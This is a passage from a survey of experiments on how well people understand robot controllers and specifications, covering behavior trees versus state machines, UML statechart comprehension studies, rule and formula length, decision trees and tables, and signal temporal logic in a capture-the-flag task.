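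The comprehension result is based on ratings, so it measures perceived understanding. The ratings were above the midpoint, yet students still needed basic training. This suggests that they found the notations approachable but had much to learn about how they work.

The comparison between notations is also partly a comparison between tools. FlexBE's lead in usability might come from its menus, its documentation or the way it displays a running mission, rather than from state machines. An experimenter could separate these causes by giving participants printed diagrams of both kinds, or by using one editor that displays both. The small difference still shows that the large gap in cyclomatic complexity (1 for any behavior tree, 14 or more for Iovino and colleagues' machines) does not obviously carry over to what people think they understand.

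### Practitioners on behavior trees

Much more favorable opinions come from people who work with robots. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, September 2026) combined three months at an automotive company in Sweden with a survey. One of the researchers visited the company weekly and helped a safety expert and an industrial researcher, both new to behavior trees, use them for a robot arm that picks and places parts. The team's existing tool, Sequence Planner, used state machines that a planning program filled in automatically.

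The participants found behavior trees easier to understand than the state machines, though the safety expert said that starting to program with them was harder. Seeing the mission as a tree made it easier to add safety and operator requirements early. The comparison was uneven, however, because Sequence Planner had little documentation and its graphical interface had become obsolete, leaving the team without a diagram of its missions. A drawn state machine with decent documentation might also have been a great improvement. The participants also helped introduce the trees, alongside a researcher who was studying them, which could have made their judgments more favorable.

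The two-month survey had 39 respondents. Ghzouli and colleagues excluded five who had never used behavior trees, which left 34. Of these, 23 worked in industry and ten in academia, and about four in five had at least two years' experience in robotics. When asked how behavior trees had affected the understanding of robot missions and decisions in their projects, 72% reported an improvement, 17% no effect and 10% a negative effect. Most (79%) agreed that behavior trees improve readability by structuring the decision logic, and only 3% disagreed.

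The 10% are only three people. Their reasons involved earlier experience with state machines or introducing behavior trees to a new audience. One respondent found state machines easier to understand but did not explain why. Another said that stakeholders were generally more familiar with state machines. Two reported that they or their colleagues needed time to grasp the flow of execution and the ticks, although both thought the benefits were worth the effort. One of them wrote that "it takes a while to rewire your brain".

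Familiarity could bias the survey in either direction. People who learned state machines first may find behavior trees confusing in ways that a month of practice would fix. But the survey included only people who had used behavior trees, reached through LinkedIn and a forum for robot programmers. Anyone who had found the notation baffling and gone back to state machines would have been less likely to answer. The question was about the effect of behavior trees on a project, so respondents may also have compared them with whatever they had before, even if that was no diagram at all. Ghzouli and colleagues propose that future studies treat prior experience with state machines as a variable. This would mean recruiting people with and without that experience and having each group read both notations.

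Practitioners were much less united on how well behavior trees scale. Of the respondents, 48% agreed that behavior trees scale effectively as systems become more complex, 19% disagreed and 32% were neutral. Four of those who compared notations on this point thought that behavior trees scaled better than state machines. One respondent preferred hierarchical state machines, in which a state can contain a smaller machine, because they keep the details together. This person explained that someone working deep in one branch of a large behavior tree still has to watch for conditions on the far side of the tree that can interrupt that branch.

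Respondents also disagreed about how much detail belongs in the tree, and 84% found this a challenge to decide. Equal shares (43% each) agreed and disagreed that very detailed trees are harder to change and maintain. Several kept their trees small by moving detail into the code behind a node, and one said that too much detail tends to obscure a tree. Moving detail into code reduces the node count, but anyone who has to debug the robot may still need to read that code, as with the bundled behaviors in Neupane and Goodrich's swarm experiments.

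### Comparing the counts with the opinions

These opinions partly support Iovino and colleagues' argument. Practitioners agree that behavior trees take time to learn, and most value the visible structure. The students rated the two notations about equally for comprehension, perhaps because they hadn't had enough practice for that structure to help them. The difference between the two groups could equally come from the tools or the kinds of people in each study.

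Cyclomatic complexity matches practitioners' opinions worst. It stays at 1 however large a tree becomes, while practitioners complain that large, detailed trees are intimidating. Node count rises with size, but it can't explain why some practitioners find a detailed tree clearer.

Edit distance has a different problem, because it counts the parts an engineer has to change but not the parts the engineer has to read first. In the tree for the five-cube mission with recharging, a single battery condition near the root can interrupt everything to its right. Adding it takes six edits, but someone who looks only at the branch for picking up a cube will not see that the robot may drive away to recharge. In the state machine, each ordinary state has its own arrow to the recharge state, so anyone who looks at the state can see the possible interruption. Those arrows account for most of the edit distance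 of 26 and make the machine harder to change, but they could also make its next action easier to predict.

Neither the ratings nor the survey answers settle whether it does, which would require testing what readers understand. Software engineers have scored readers' answers to questions about state diagrams with different numbers of states. To compare notations, an experimenter could show people Iovino and colleagues' two controllers for the same mission, name the current action, say that the battery has just fallen below 20%, and ask what the robot does next. A harder question would use the two trees that differ only in the order of their branches and ask which robot delivers the cube. Readers could answer both questions from the diagrams alone, before seeing a tool that highlights the running node.

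## Experiments on state diagrams with more or fewer states

The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a standard set of diagrams that software engineers use to plan programs. One of these, the statechart, extends the finite-state machine. A transition fires when a named event arrives, such as a button press, and it may also have a guard, a condition that must hold for it to fire. A state can have entry actions, exit actions, and activities that run while the system stays in that state. In the 2000s, Marcela Genero, Mario Piattini, José Cruz-Lemus and colleagues, most of them in Spain, ran a long series of experiments on how well people read statecharts.

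### Which counts go with understanding

*Defining Metrics for UML Statechart Diagrams in a Methodological Way* (Genero, Miranda and Piattini, 2003) proposes size metrics for statecharts and tests them as indicators of how easy a diagram is to understand. In an early experiment and its replication, teachers and students at the University of Castilla-La Mancha did comprehension tasks on 20 diagrams. *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) reports that activities, guards, transitions and simple states (states with no others inside them) influenced understanding most.

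The 20 diagrams covered a broad range of values for each metric, so restricted range was probably not a problem. But diagrams with more states usually have more transitions and guards too, which makes it harder to tell which feature caused the difficulty. The diagrams also described different systems, some of which may have been inherently harder to understand.

A later analysis dealt with the overlap by grouping the counts. Cruz-Lemus, Maes and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of structural complexity on the understandability of UML statechart diagrams*, used data from three experiments to build a regression model, an equation that predicts understanding from a diagram's features. They chose a technique suited to experiments in which each person reads several diagrams. The model has three dimensions of complexity:

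- size and control flow, which covers the numbers of states, events, guards and transitions
- the actions on entering or leaving a state
- the sequence of actions while the system stays in a state

Each dimension had a significant effect on understanding. However, a designer can't tell from significance alone how many more mistakes people would make with ten extra states, and the first dimension doesn't separate states from transitions. The other two dimensions show why a state count can be a poor proxy for readability, since two four-state machines can differ greatly in what happens inside each state. A 2007 working paper on the same study called the model preliminary, and no other group appears to have repeated the regression.

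### Grouping states to make a diagram look smaller

A composite state is a state that contains other states. In the foraging machine, "go to the nest" and "wander" could sit inside a composite state called "work". One arrow from the border of "work" to the turning state would then replace the two obstacle arrows, because it applies whichever inner state is active. This grouping would raise the total number of states from three to four, but it would lower the number of transitions from six to five and the number of top-level states from three to two, without changing what the robot does.

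Composite states can save more arrows in larger machines. In Iovino and colleagues' five-cube machine, a single arrow from a composite state could replace the many separate arrows to the recharge state. But a reader looking at an inner state would then have to remember to check the composite state's border for arrows too.

Software engineers commonly believe that grouping states into composite states makes statecharts easier to understand. The earlier experiments on 20 diagrams found no clear effect of composite states. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues considered this suspicious and ran five more experiments in 2005 and 2006, in which people answered the same questions about a system drawn either with composite states or flat. The diagrams had 10 to 25 states.

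In the first two experiments, each student read diagrams of a cash machine and a phone call, one grouped and one flat, and answered six questions about each. Students had to work out, for example, which state the system would reach after certain events, or the shortest sequence of events from one state to another. Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating the Effect of Composite States*, measured efficiency as the number of correct answers divided by the time taken. The 55 fourth-year students at the University of Murcia, who had already taken a full software engineering course, were 58% more efficient with the grouped diagrams. The 178 second-year students at the University of Alicante were 17% less efficient with them. Both differences were significant, and the researchers concluded that grouping helps people who have some experience with it.

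Their 2009 analysis left out time, on the grounds that speed doesn't show how well people did a task. The percentages of correct answers gave no such advantage to either group of students:

| Date | Readers | System | Correct, grouped | Correct, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | 55 fourth-year students | Cash machine | 95% | 97% |
| | | Phone call | 93% | 95% |
| March 2005 | 178 second-year students | Cash machine | 97% | 96% |
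| | | Phone call | 90% | 95% |
| February 2006 | 14 PhD students | Cash machine | 68% | 80% |
| | | Alarm clock | 79% | 87% |
| May 2006 | 13 undergraduates | Cash machine | 91% | 92% |
| | | Alarm clock | 95% | 87% |
| October 2006 | 24 professionals | Digital watch | 75% | 64% |

In the 2005 experiment, nearly everybody got nearly everything right, so accuracy could differ little between the two kinds of diagram. The fourth-year students with grouped diagrams were faster but no more accurate. Leaving out time therefore removed the only measure on which the diagrams could differ much.

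### Understanding, remembering and using a diagram

For the 2006 experiments, the researchers wrote harder questions and added two measures from Richard Mayer's theory of how people learn from words and pictures. Effectiveness was still the share of correct answers people gave while they had the diagram. The researchers then took the diagram away to measure retention and transfer. Retention was the share of blanks people could fill in when given an incomplete description of the system, and transfer was their score on problems whose answers weren't shown directly in the diagram.

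Neither the 14 PhD students nor the 13 undergraduates showed a significant difference on any of the three measures. With six or seven readers per diagram, only a very large difference would have shown up reliably.

The last experiment took place at Soluziona, a Spanish software company. After a seminar and a preliminary test, the researchers split the professionals into two balanced groups of 12. One received a grouped diagram of a four-button digital watch, and the other received a flat one. The effectiveness test had ten true-or-false statements, such as that pressing a certain button twice leads back to the time display. The transfer tasks included predicting the result of a series of button presses and adding the watch's light to the diagram. This was one of the few experiments in which people had to change a state machine as well as read it.

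The grouped diagram gave better effectiveness (75% against 64%) and transfer (37% against 26%), but worse retention (78% against 89%). Guessing would score 50% on true-or-false statements, so the flat-diagram group's effectiveness was not far above chance. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues report all three differences as highly significant, but this appears to be a mistake. We can reproduce their test values from the published averages and spreads by testing whether both groups' average scores were zero, but not by testing whether the groups differed. Their meta-analysis, which combines the experiments, gives p-values for the professionals of 0.088 for effectiveness, 0.173 for transfer and 0.011 for retention, so only the retention difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

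### The combined results

The meta-analysis expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. A negative number means that people did better with flat diagrams. The combined effect on effectiveness across all five experiments was −0.33 and significant. The effects on transfer (+0.19) and retention (−0.19) were small and not significant. Cruz-Lemus and colleagues concluded that composite states might help people acquire knowledge from a diagram, but cast doubt on their value for understanding or memorizing it. They suspected that composite states help experienced readers more and become more useful as tasks get harder.

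Even the combined effect of −0.33 is probably too large. The most extreme effect included in it is −2.99, for the cash machine among the fourth-year students, although the two groups' average scores differed by only two percentage points. The 27 students with the grouped diagram got eight of 162 answers wrong. One wrong answer lowers a student's score by 17 points, so the standard deviation must be at least seven or eight points, but the published figure is 0.8. If we use the smallest possible standard deviation for both groups, this effect shrinks to about −0.27 and the combined effect to about −0.20.

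About two-thirds of the weight in that average comes from the 178 second-year students, who had only a short introduction to composite states. So the combined result is mainly evidence about beginners, and it shows a small disadvantage from grouping. The 2005 efficiency scores are the best evidence that more experienced readers benefit, but they come from a single class.

### Nesting depth

Composite states can contain other composite states, so nesting depth, the number of levels, is another possible size metric, as it is for logical formulas. In an experiment published in 2005, 38 students at the University of Murcia answered questions about the same system drawn with zero, one or two levels of nesting. The 2009 paper reports that the version without nesting was easiest to understand. In their first account, however, the researchers described the results as inconclusive and called for tests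 with more complex diagrams.

The flat version of a diagram has the least nesting but usually the most arrows. If it really was the easiest to read, its extra arrows did less harm than the extra levels in the nested versions. This might be true only of small diagrams, where a reader can still follow every arrow. If 25 states can all lead to the same emergency stop, the extra arrows might do more harm than the extra levels.

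### Experiments since 2010

In July and August 2018, Estivill-Castro and Hexel of Griffith University in Australia repeated part of this work and extended it. *Resolving the Asymmetry of On-Exit versus On-Entry in Executable Models of Behaviour* (2019) reports that they gave the 2005 questionnaire about the phone call to 18 students on one campus and 20 on another. On each campus, half the students had the grouped diagram and half the flat one. They found no evidence of a difference in efficiency, though with nine or ten readers per diagram on each campus they could easily have missed a moderate one.

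They also noticed that the two phone-call diagrams are not equivalent. The flat one has far fewer transitions than the grouped one implies, so its readers had a simpler machine to understand. The phone call was the system on which the 178 second-year students had done significantly worse with grouping, so some of that disadvantage may come from comparing two different machines.

Estivill-Castro and Hexel's other experiments used a small statechart for a toaster oven. It has a "door open" state and a "heating" state, which contains "toasting" and "baking". If someone opens the door during toasting, the oven leaves two states at once. It disarms its timer, switches off the heater and then turns on the lamp, and the reader has to find these actions in three places. Students did better on questions about entry actions than on those about exit actions. The average gap was 3.0 points for 51 students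 on one campus and 2.1 points for 26 on the other, with eight questions scored as plus or minus one point. This result fits the 2010 regression, in which entry and exit actions mattered, although the earliest experiments had found no link between the number of exit actions and understanding.

On the two campuses, 32% and 38% of students also wrongly believed the statechart implied that the door-open event always came before the door-closed event. A statechart specifies how the system responds to events, but not the order in which they arrive. With a robot controller, the same mistake could lead a reader to predict the wrong rollout.

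The researchers also tested a type of state machine that they recommend for robots. Its transitions have conditions but no events, and the machine checks them in a fixed order, so it resembles the foraging machine more than a statechart does. When students predicted the output of a simple machine of this type, graduate students scored significantly higher than undergraduates on accuracy divided by time, both on the first campus (21 students) and on the second (18). When two machines took turns running, undergraduates tended to follow each one separately and had trouble interleaving the turns. A second machine evidently makes prediction harder in a way that adding the two state counts would not capture.

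In the last experiment, three groups of students answered the same eight questions about the oven, using either the statechart or one of two versions built from the robot-style machines. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly. Students did better with one of the robot-style versions on the four questions where events could arrive while the oven was still carrying out an action, and better with the statechart on the other four. Nearly all the students had substantial trouble with most of the questions, even though the statechart has just four states. In a follow-up, *The Understandability of Models for Behaviour*, Estivill-Castro and Hexel (2020) concluded that expertise in working with such models is essential to understanding them.

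*Comprehensibility of system models during test design* (Felderer and Herrmann, 2018) compared notations instead of sizes. In the study, 84 students at two institutions read state machines and activity diagrams, UML's version of flowcharts. The students understood activity diagrams better but made more errors when they used them to write test cases. Comprehension questions alone can therefore miss problems that appear when people use a diagram. No one appears to have repeated the watch experiment with professionals.

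### Applying the results to robot controllers

The statechart questions are close to step prediction, since the reader starts in a named state, gets a named event and follows the matching arrow. A question with several events in a row looks like rollout prediction, but it lists the events, whereas with a robot the reader has to work them out from the scene. The experiments are therefore better evidence about following the arrows in a robot's state machine than about predicting where the robot ends up.

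The diagrams also described familiar systems (cash machines, telephones and watches), and no group answered the questions without a diagram, so the experiments don't show how much prior knowledge helped. Readers of an evolved controller would get less help from prior knowledge, because nothing in the search favours strategies that a person would expect.

Most of the readers were students, including 260 of the 284 people in the five experiments on grouping. The professionals averaged only two years' experience in object-oriented development, and half of them had never used UML on a real project. An engineer who works with state machines every day may read grouped diagrams much more easily. If so, the results understate how much grouping could help such a reader, but testing that would require recruiting people with years of practice.

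The diagrams in those five experiments, with 10 to 25 states, are closest to large controllers that people write by hand. Iovino and colleagues' largest delivery machine has 25 states, the top of that range. The controllers that AutoMoDe produces have at most four states, so grouping can remove few transitions. If every state leads to every other, a four-state machine has twelve transitions, and putting three of the states inside a composite state with one shared exit reduces them to ten.

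## Experiments on the length of rules and logical formulas

A count of states leaves out the conditions on the arrows between them, and a single condition can range from "obstacle ahead" to a long combination of ands, ors and nots. In a rule set, such conditions make up most of the controller. In experiments published between 2011 and 2019, four research groups had people read rules, trees or formulas and work out what followed in a particular case. Most questions were step predictions or checks on a single step.

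### One formula in several formats

Suppose the foraging robot's charger is in the nest. The robot now goes to the nest when it is carrying food or its battery is low, unless an obstacle is ahead. Logicians have several standard formats for writing such a condition, and the versions below are true in exactly the same situations.

| Format | When the robot goes to the nest | Conditions to read |
|---|---|---|
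| Conjunctive normal form: an "and" of "ors" | no obstacle, and (carrying food or battery low) | 3 |
| Disjunctive normal form (DNF): an "or" of "ands" | (no obstacle and carrying food) or (no obstacle and battery low) | 4 |
| DNF whose alternatives never overlap | (no obstacle and carrying food) or (no obstacle and no food and battery low) | 5 |
| Nested form whose alternatives never overlap | no obstacle, and (carrying food, or (no food and battery low)) | 4 |
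| Negated connectives | neither of: obstacle ahead; neither of (carrying food, battery low) | 3 |
| Full list of situations | (no obstacle, food, battery low) or (no obstacle, food, battery fine) or (no obstacle, no food, battery low) | 9 |

Some of these formats exist to make formulas easier for computers to process. If the alternatives in a formula never overlap, for example, a program can count the situations the formula covers by adding up the number each alternative covers. Computer scientists call translation into such a format knowledge compilation, and it can make formulas much longer. Ten true-or-false conditions give 1,024 possible situations, so a full list may run to hundreds of lines.

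### Predicting a driver, a triage agent and a game player

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested whether the formats for logical formulas that help computers also help people. They built simulated agents for highway driving, for sorting casualties by urgency, and for chopsticks, a hand game that involves adding up fingers. A program watched each agent act and summarized in disjunctive normal form (DNF) when it took a given action. Hayes and Shah had used the same technique in 2017 to make robots explain their control code, assuming that people find DNF easy to read.

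Booth and colleagues translated each summary into the other formats and wrote it in English as an indented list, with phrases such as "all of" and "one or more of". Participants saw a situation and a list and decided whether the agent would take the action (e.g. whether the purple car would speed up). The 25 participants, recruited at MIT, each answered 60 questions in about an hour, with no time limit per question. On average, they rated their familiarity with logic at 3.6 out of 5.

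The researchers also dealt with a weakness of the statechart experiments, in which readers could rely on what they already knew about telephones and cash machines. In each of the three settings, they built a second agent that behaved badly. The faulty driver, for example, might merge left when a vehicle was already there. Of the 60 questions, 12 were about these faulty agents. Someone who ignored the formulas and answered from common sense would have scored 80% if that common sense was right about every sensible agent and wrong about every faulty one.

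Participants averaged 92.6% accuracy, so most of them must have been reading the formulas. They took an average of 32.5 seconds per question. Formula size, measured as the number of nodes in a graph of the formula, predicted how long people took and how confident they felt (p < 0.001 for both), but not their accuracy (p = 0.946).

The published table lists 8 degrees of freedom (the number of separate quantities a test estimates) for the formula-size tests, but both published p-values fit 1 degree of freedom. With 8, the test value for confidence, 15.767, would give p = 0.046, and the one for accuracy, 0.005, would give a p-value of almost exactly 1. If 1 is correct, the test checked for a steady rise or fall in accuracy as formulas grew, and it could easily have missed a sudden drop above some length.

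A stronger reason not to conclude that size has no effect on accuracy is that the main experiment left out formulas long enough to make readers give up. Booth and colleagues had planned to include two more formats, the full list of situations and a version of the nested form in which every alternative has to mention the same conditions. These produced the longest formulas, and the researchers dropped both because people in pilot studies were unwilling to engage with them. That refusal is evidence that size matters, although the paper gives no numbers for it. The main experiment also left few errors to explain, about 111 in 1,500 answers (7.4%).

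The choice of format made little difference. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) was no better than the other formats on accuracy, time or confidence. People took somewhat longer with formulas that worked like a decision tree, testing one condition at a time (p = 0.025). They were a little more confident when the parts of each "and" had no conditions in common (p = 0.040). But the researchers ran 24 such tests, and about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if none of these properties had an effect.

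The setting affected all three measures (p < 0.001 for each). Seventeen participants called chopsticks the hardest setting, and some blamed the arithmetic. Checking "my right hand knocks out my opponent's left" takes an addition and a mental change of viewpoint, while "my exit is next" can be checked at a glance. A node count does not distinguish between these two conditions, or between the simple and probabilistic conditions in AutoMoDe's controllers.

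Participants also had an easier task than someone reading a whole controller, because they saw only the formula for the action in each question. A reader would need separate formulas for turning, going to the nest and wandering to cover the original foraging controller this way. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, though other researchers have since tested readers on temporal-logic specifications, which are formulas about what a robot does over time.

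### "None of" and "otherwise"

Negated connectives were the only feature of the formulas themselves that affected accuracy, and the statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.046). The interviews afterwards are more persuasive. When asked which connectives were hard, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of", and people kept naming it after the interviewers stopped including it in their list of examples. One explained that "none of" was hard to track because they usually looked for true statements. Ten participants also complained about double negatives. Only one mentioned "not both", which Booth and colleagues had expected to be the difficult one because English has the word "nor" but no word for "not both".

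Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, found the same difficulty with a different notation, decision trees. They asked people whether a tree agreed with a statement about animals, and some statements contained a negation. People answered these more slowly and less accurately, and rated them as harder. Negation had a larger effect than any difference in the size or shape of the trees.

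A size metric can fail to capture how hard a format is to read. In the table of formats, the version with negated connectives has three conditions, as few as any other, but it is probably the one most people would have to read twice.

The "otherwise" in the last line of the original foraging controller is also a negation, though it is easy to overlook. In a list of ten rules, a final "otherwise" means that none of the nine earlier conditions holds. Readers who start at the top can rule out the conditions one at a time, which may be much easier than reading "none of" in a formula. Readers who jump straight to the line about wandering have to work out the negation from the earlier rules. The experiments don't cover this case, but it would be easy to test by asking questions about the same rules written with "otherwise" and with the conditions spelled out.

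### Longer rule sets, new concepts and repeated terms

Booth and colleagues took their formulas from simulated agents, so formula size varied along with everything else about an agent's behavior. For *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues wrote rule sets by hand so that they could change one feature at a time. Their longer paper, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), adds the exact results and an account of their pilot studies.

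The rules described the tastes or medical needs of imaginary aliens, which kept participants from relying on what they knew about food or medicine. One rule might mean that an alien that is nodding on a sunny day wants either spices or a meal of vegetables and grains. Participants saw three facts about an alien, its rules and a list of which foods or drugs belonged to which category. They then did one of three tasks:

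- choose something that would satisfy the alien (simulation, which is step prediction)
- check whether a suggested meal or drug would do so (verification)
- decide whether the answer would change if one of the facts were different (counterfactual)

The researchers ran six online experiments between July and December 2018, three with recipes and three with medicines. They recruited 150 people for each experiment and excluded anyone who did not get all three practice questions right within two attempts. This removed more than half, leaving between 52 and 70 people per experiment and 367 in all. The results therefore describe people already fairly comfortable with logic and probably overstate how well the general public would do.

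The average effects on response time were as follows:

| Change to the rule set | Values tested | Extra time with medicines | Extra time with recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2, 5 or 10 lines | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | 2 or 5 terms | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 1, 3 or 5 concepts | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 2 to 5 repetitions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

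Going from two lines to ten therefore added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. The effect of repetition was not significant in either setting. Lage and colleagues write that the effects of lines and output terms on time were significant only with recipes, but by their own p-values and correction for the number of tests, these effects were significant only with medicines. The effects have the same direction and roughly the same size in both settings, so the mix-up changes little.

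None of these features had a significant effect on accuracy. The estimated effects of the number of lines are close to zero, and if anything people did slightly better with more lines. More output terms, however, went with lower accuracy in both settings (p = 0.011 and p = 0.077 before the correction). If 90% of answers were right with two terms, the estimates imply about 86% with five. This is weak evidence, but rules with many terms might well cause more mistakes than lists with many lines, because a reader has to process every term in the line that applies and can skip most of the other lines.

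The task made a much bigger difference. In the experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were about four to five times lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions, and the counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer.

In the foraging example, a designer could define "needs the nest" as "carrying food or battery low" and then write "if it needs the nest and no obstacle is ahead, go to the nest". Lage and colleagues expected such definitions to save time, but people were 13 seconds faster with medicines and 8 seconds faster with recipes when the conditions were written out in full, although the lines were longer. Readers may have to look up the definition of a new name and then find their place again.

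This result counts against the idea that moving detail into named bundles makes a controller easier to read, as some practitioners do with behavior trees. But the experiment tested names in an unfavorable setting. Each concept was new and appeared only twice, and participants needed every concept to reach the answer. An engineer who has used a "go to charger" subtree for a month doesn't need to look it up. Lage and colleagues mention earlier work by Schmid and colleagues in which meaningful intermediate concepts sometimes sped people up. More recently, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, studied explanations that leave out irrelevant details or cluster them together, and measured reasoning performance separately from mental effort.

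The 2018 experiments extended those in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which used only verification questions, with 2, 6 or 10 lines. There too, extra lines and new concepts slowed people much more than repetition did, and readers seemed to prefer one complex line to several simple ones. The main results on time have held up in two rounds of experiments, though the same team ran both.

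### Decision trees and tables

Lage and colleagues' participants had to look for the line that applied. In a decision tree, the reader follows the tests to the answer and may not need much of the tree for a given question. Piltaver and colleagues measured this with question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question. In the foraging tree, predicting a step has question depth 1 when the robot has an obstacle ahead and 2 otherwise.

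Their trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal and reptile. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, 4 to 20 nodes, and two to four branches at each test. The 69 participants in Slovenia and Croatia were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and students. Of these, 52 answered all 98 questions and 17 did only the classification task. The four tasks with right and wrong answers varied a lot in difficulty:

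| Task | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Say what would have to change for a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Find the unusual property of some animals in a class | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Classifying an animal corresponds to step prediction. On this task, greater question depth made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons and had no effect on accuracy. In the other tasks, accuracy tended to fall with question depth, but not significantly. Adding leaves also slowed people down, though less consistently, and mainly when the question wasn't trivial. The number of leaves mattered more for finding unusual properties, because the reader has to scan most of the tree.

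The participants also rated how comprehensible whole trees were. Across 11 trees, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.74 with the sum of the leaves' depths. Question depth was a better guide than leaf count to how long one answer took. These results fit Lipton's distinction between reading a whole model and working through one output. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases near the top of the tree, which shortens the path to a typical answer without removing any nodes.

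Experience made a large difference on the harder tasks. The data-mining experts were right 89% of the time on unusual properties, compared with 64% for the students. On saying what would have to change, the experts were right 96% of the time and the students 83%. The two groups did equally well at checking statements. An experiment that used only students and only the hardest task would make these trees look much less readable than one that used experts and asked for classifications. Piltaver and colleagues proposed a follow-up with larger trees and more people, but no one appears to have run it.

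They had borrowed some of their tasks from *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), which compared decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary rules, and rules based on weighted sums of the inputs. In that study, 51 business students who had never used any of these notations assessed credit applications. The students classified an applicant, checked a statement against the model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables.

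A controller is often larger when written as a table. The original foraging robot's full table has four rows with two conditions each, or eight entries, while the ordered rules mention only two conditions. But exactly one row of the table applies in any situation, so the reader can ignore the rest and has no "otherwise" to work out. This may be why the tables did so well, and if so, the extra entries helped. The advantage can't last indefinitely, because full tables grow quickly as conditions are added. Piltaver and colleagues cite the study as agreeing with their finding that, within one notation, people find larger trees harder.

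Other experiments have favored trees over rules. Booth and colleagues point out that the studies differ in what they measured (accuracy alone, opinions, or a combination that included speed) and in how experienced their readers were.

### Time limits and accuracy

In all three experiments that varied controller size and timed the answers, larger controllers slowed readers, but size had no significant effect on accuracy. One explanation is that people read long formulas more slowly and check their answers, so they still get them right. Lage and colleagues told participants that accuracy was their main goal and speed came second, and they think this is why the effects of size appeared in response times instead of accuracy.

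People with limited time can't compensate for a larger controller by reading for longer. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question about a controller correctly 95% of the time if they finish reading it, whether it is small or large, and half the time if they have to guess. Without a time limit, accuracy is 95% for both controllers, so an experiment would show no effect of size on accuracy. With a 30-second limit, if 90% of people finish the small controller but only 30% finish the large one, accuracy is about 91% for the small controller and 64% for the large one.

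In pilot studies by Lage and colleagues, asking people to answer quickly or within a time limit led to much lower accuracy, because people guessed as time ran out instead of leaving a question unanswered. The researchers expect that a time limit would turn the effects on response time into effects on accuracy. They don't report the pilot results separately for short and long rule sets, so it is unclear how much faster accuracy would fall with the longer ones.

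Accuracy can also fall without a time limit if the task is hard enough. In Piltaver and colleagues' experiment, accuracy stayed level across questions that people answered in under ten seconds and declined across the slower ones. In another experiment, accuracy was also lower with eight-input models than with two-input models.

The published times may understate how much harder larger rule sets are to follow, because Lage and colleagues calculated them only from correct answers. This leaves out anyone who got lost in a long rule set and chose wrongly. A supervisor watching a live robot also wouldn't have the 32.5 seconds that Booth and colleagues' participants took on average to work out one choice. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second would make 325 choices in that time.

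## Checking robot specifications in a capture-the-flag game

Most of the experiments on rules and formulas asked about one situation at a time. Someone approving a robot needs to know whether anything it might do would end badly. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested people on this harder task with a simple capture-the-flag game. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports that people were right less than half the time.

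The participants read specifications instead of controllers. A specification sets limits, and the robot's planning software may choose any plan that stays within them. An example for the foraging robot is "Reach the nest within 30 seconds and never touch a wall." Thousands of routes might satisfy this specification, and the person checking it has to consider them all.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) define it in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, the follow-up to the 2023 experiment. Its basic parts are comparisons, such as "the distance to the opponent is more than 1". The operator G ("globally") requires a comparison to hold at every moment of a given period, and F ("finally") requires it to hold at least once. A short specification might be:

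G[0,30] (distance to opponent > 1) ∧ F[0,30] (distance to flag < 1)

In words, the robot stays more than one square away from the opponent from step 0 to step 30, and at some point in that time it reaches the flag. (The symbol ∧ means "and".)

If the first period were [0,20] instead of [0,30], the formula would have the same number of symbols, but a robot that passes right next to the opponent at step 22 and reaches the flag at step 25 would satisfy it. Whether this can happen depends on the map, since the opponent may stand far from any route the robot could take. A reader has to work out both what the formula permits and what the map makes possible.

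Computer programs can prove facts about such formulas because their meaning is exact. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse this precision with being interpretable to people. To find out how often researchers back up claims of interpretability, Siu and colleagues searched a database for temporal logic papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 papers, 25 claimed that formal specifications were interpretable. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support their method, but none built those findings into its algorithm. None of the 25 had anyone other than its authors try to interpret the specifications.

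### Does blue always win?

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and some by writing to research groups in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a system does. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60.

A case consisted of a grid map and a specification for the blue team. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved and were absent from some maps. Participants chose among three answers:

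- valid, because every plan that meets the specification wins
- invalid, because no plan can meet it
- invalid, because some plans that meet it lose

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They earned $5 plus 67 cents per correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

Participants saw the specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree whose nodes were the formula's conditions. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. Because the text spelled out every symbol, unfamiliar notation can't be the main reason for the poor results.

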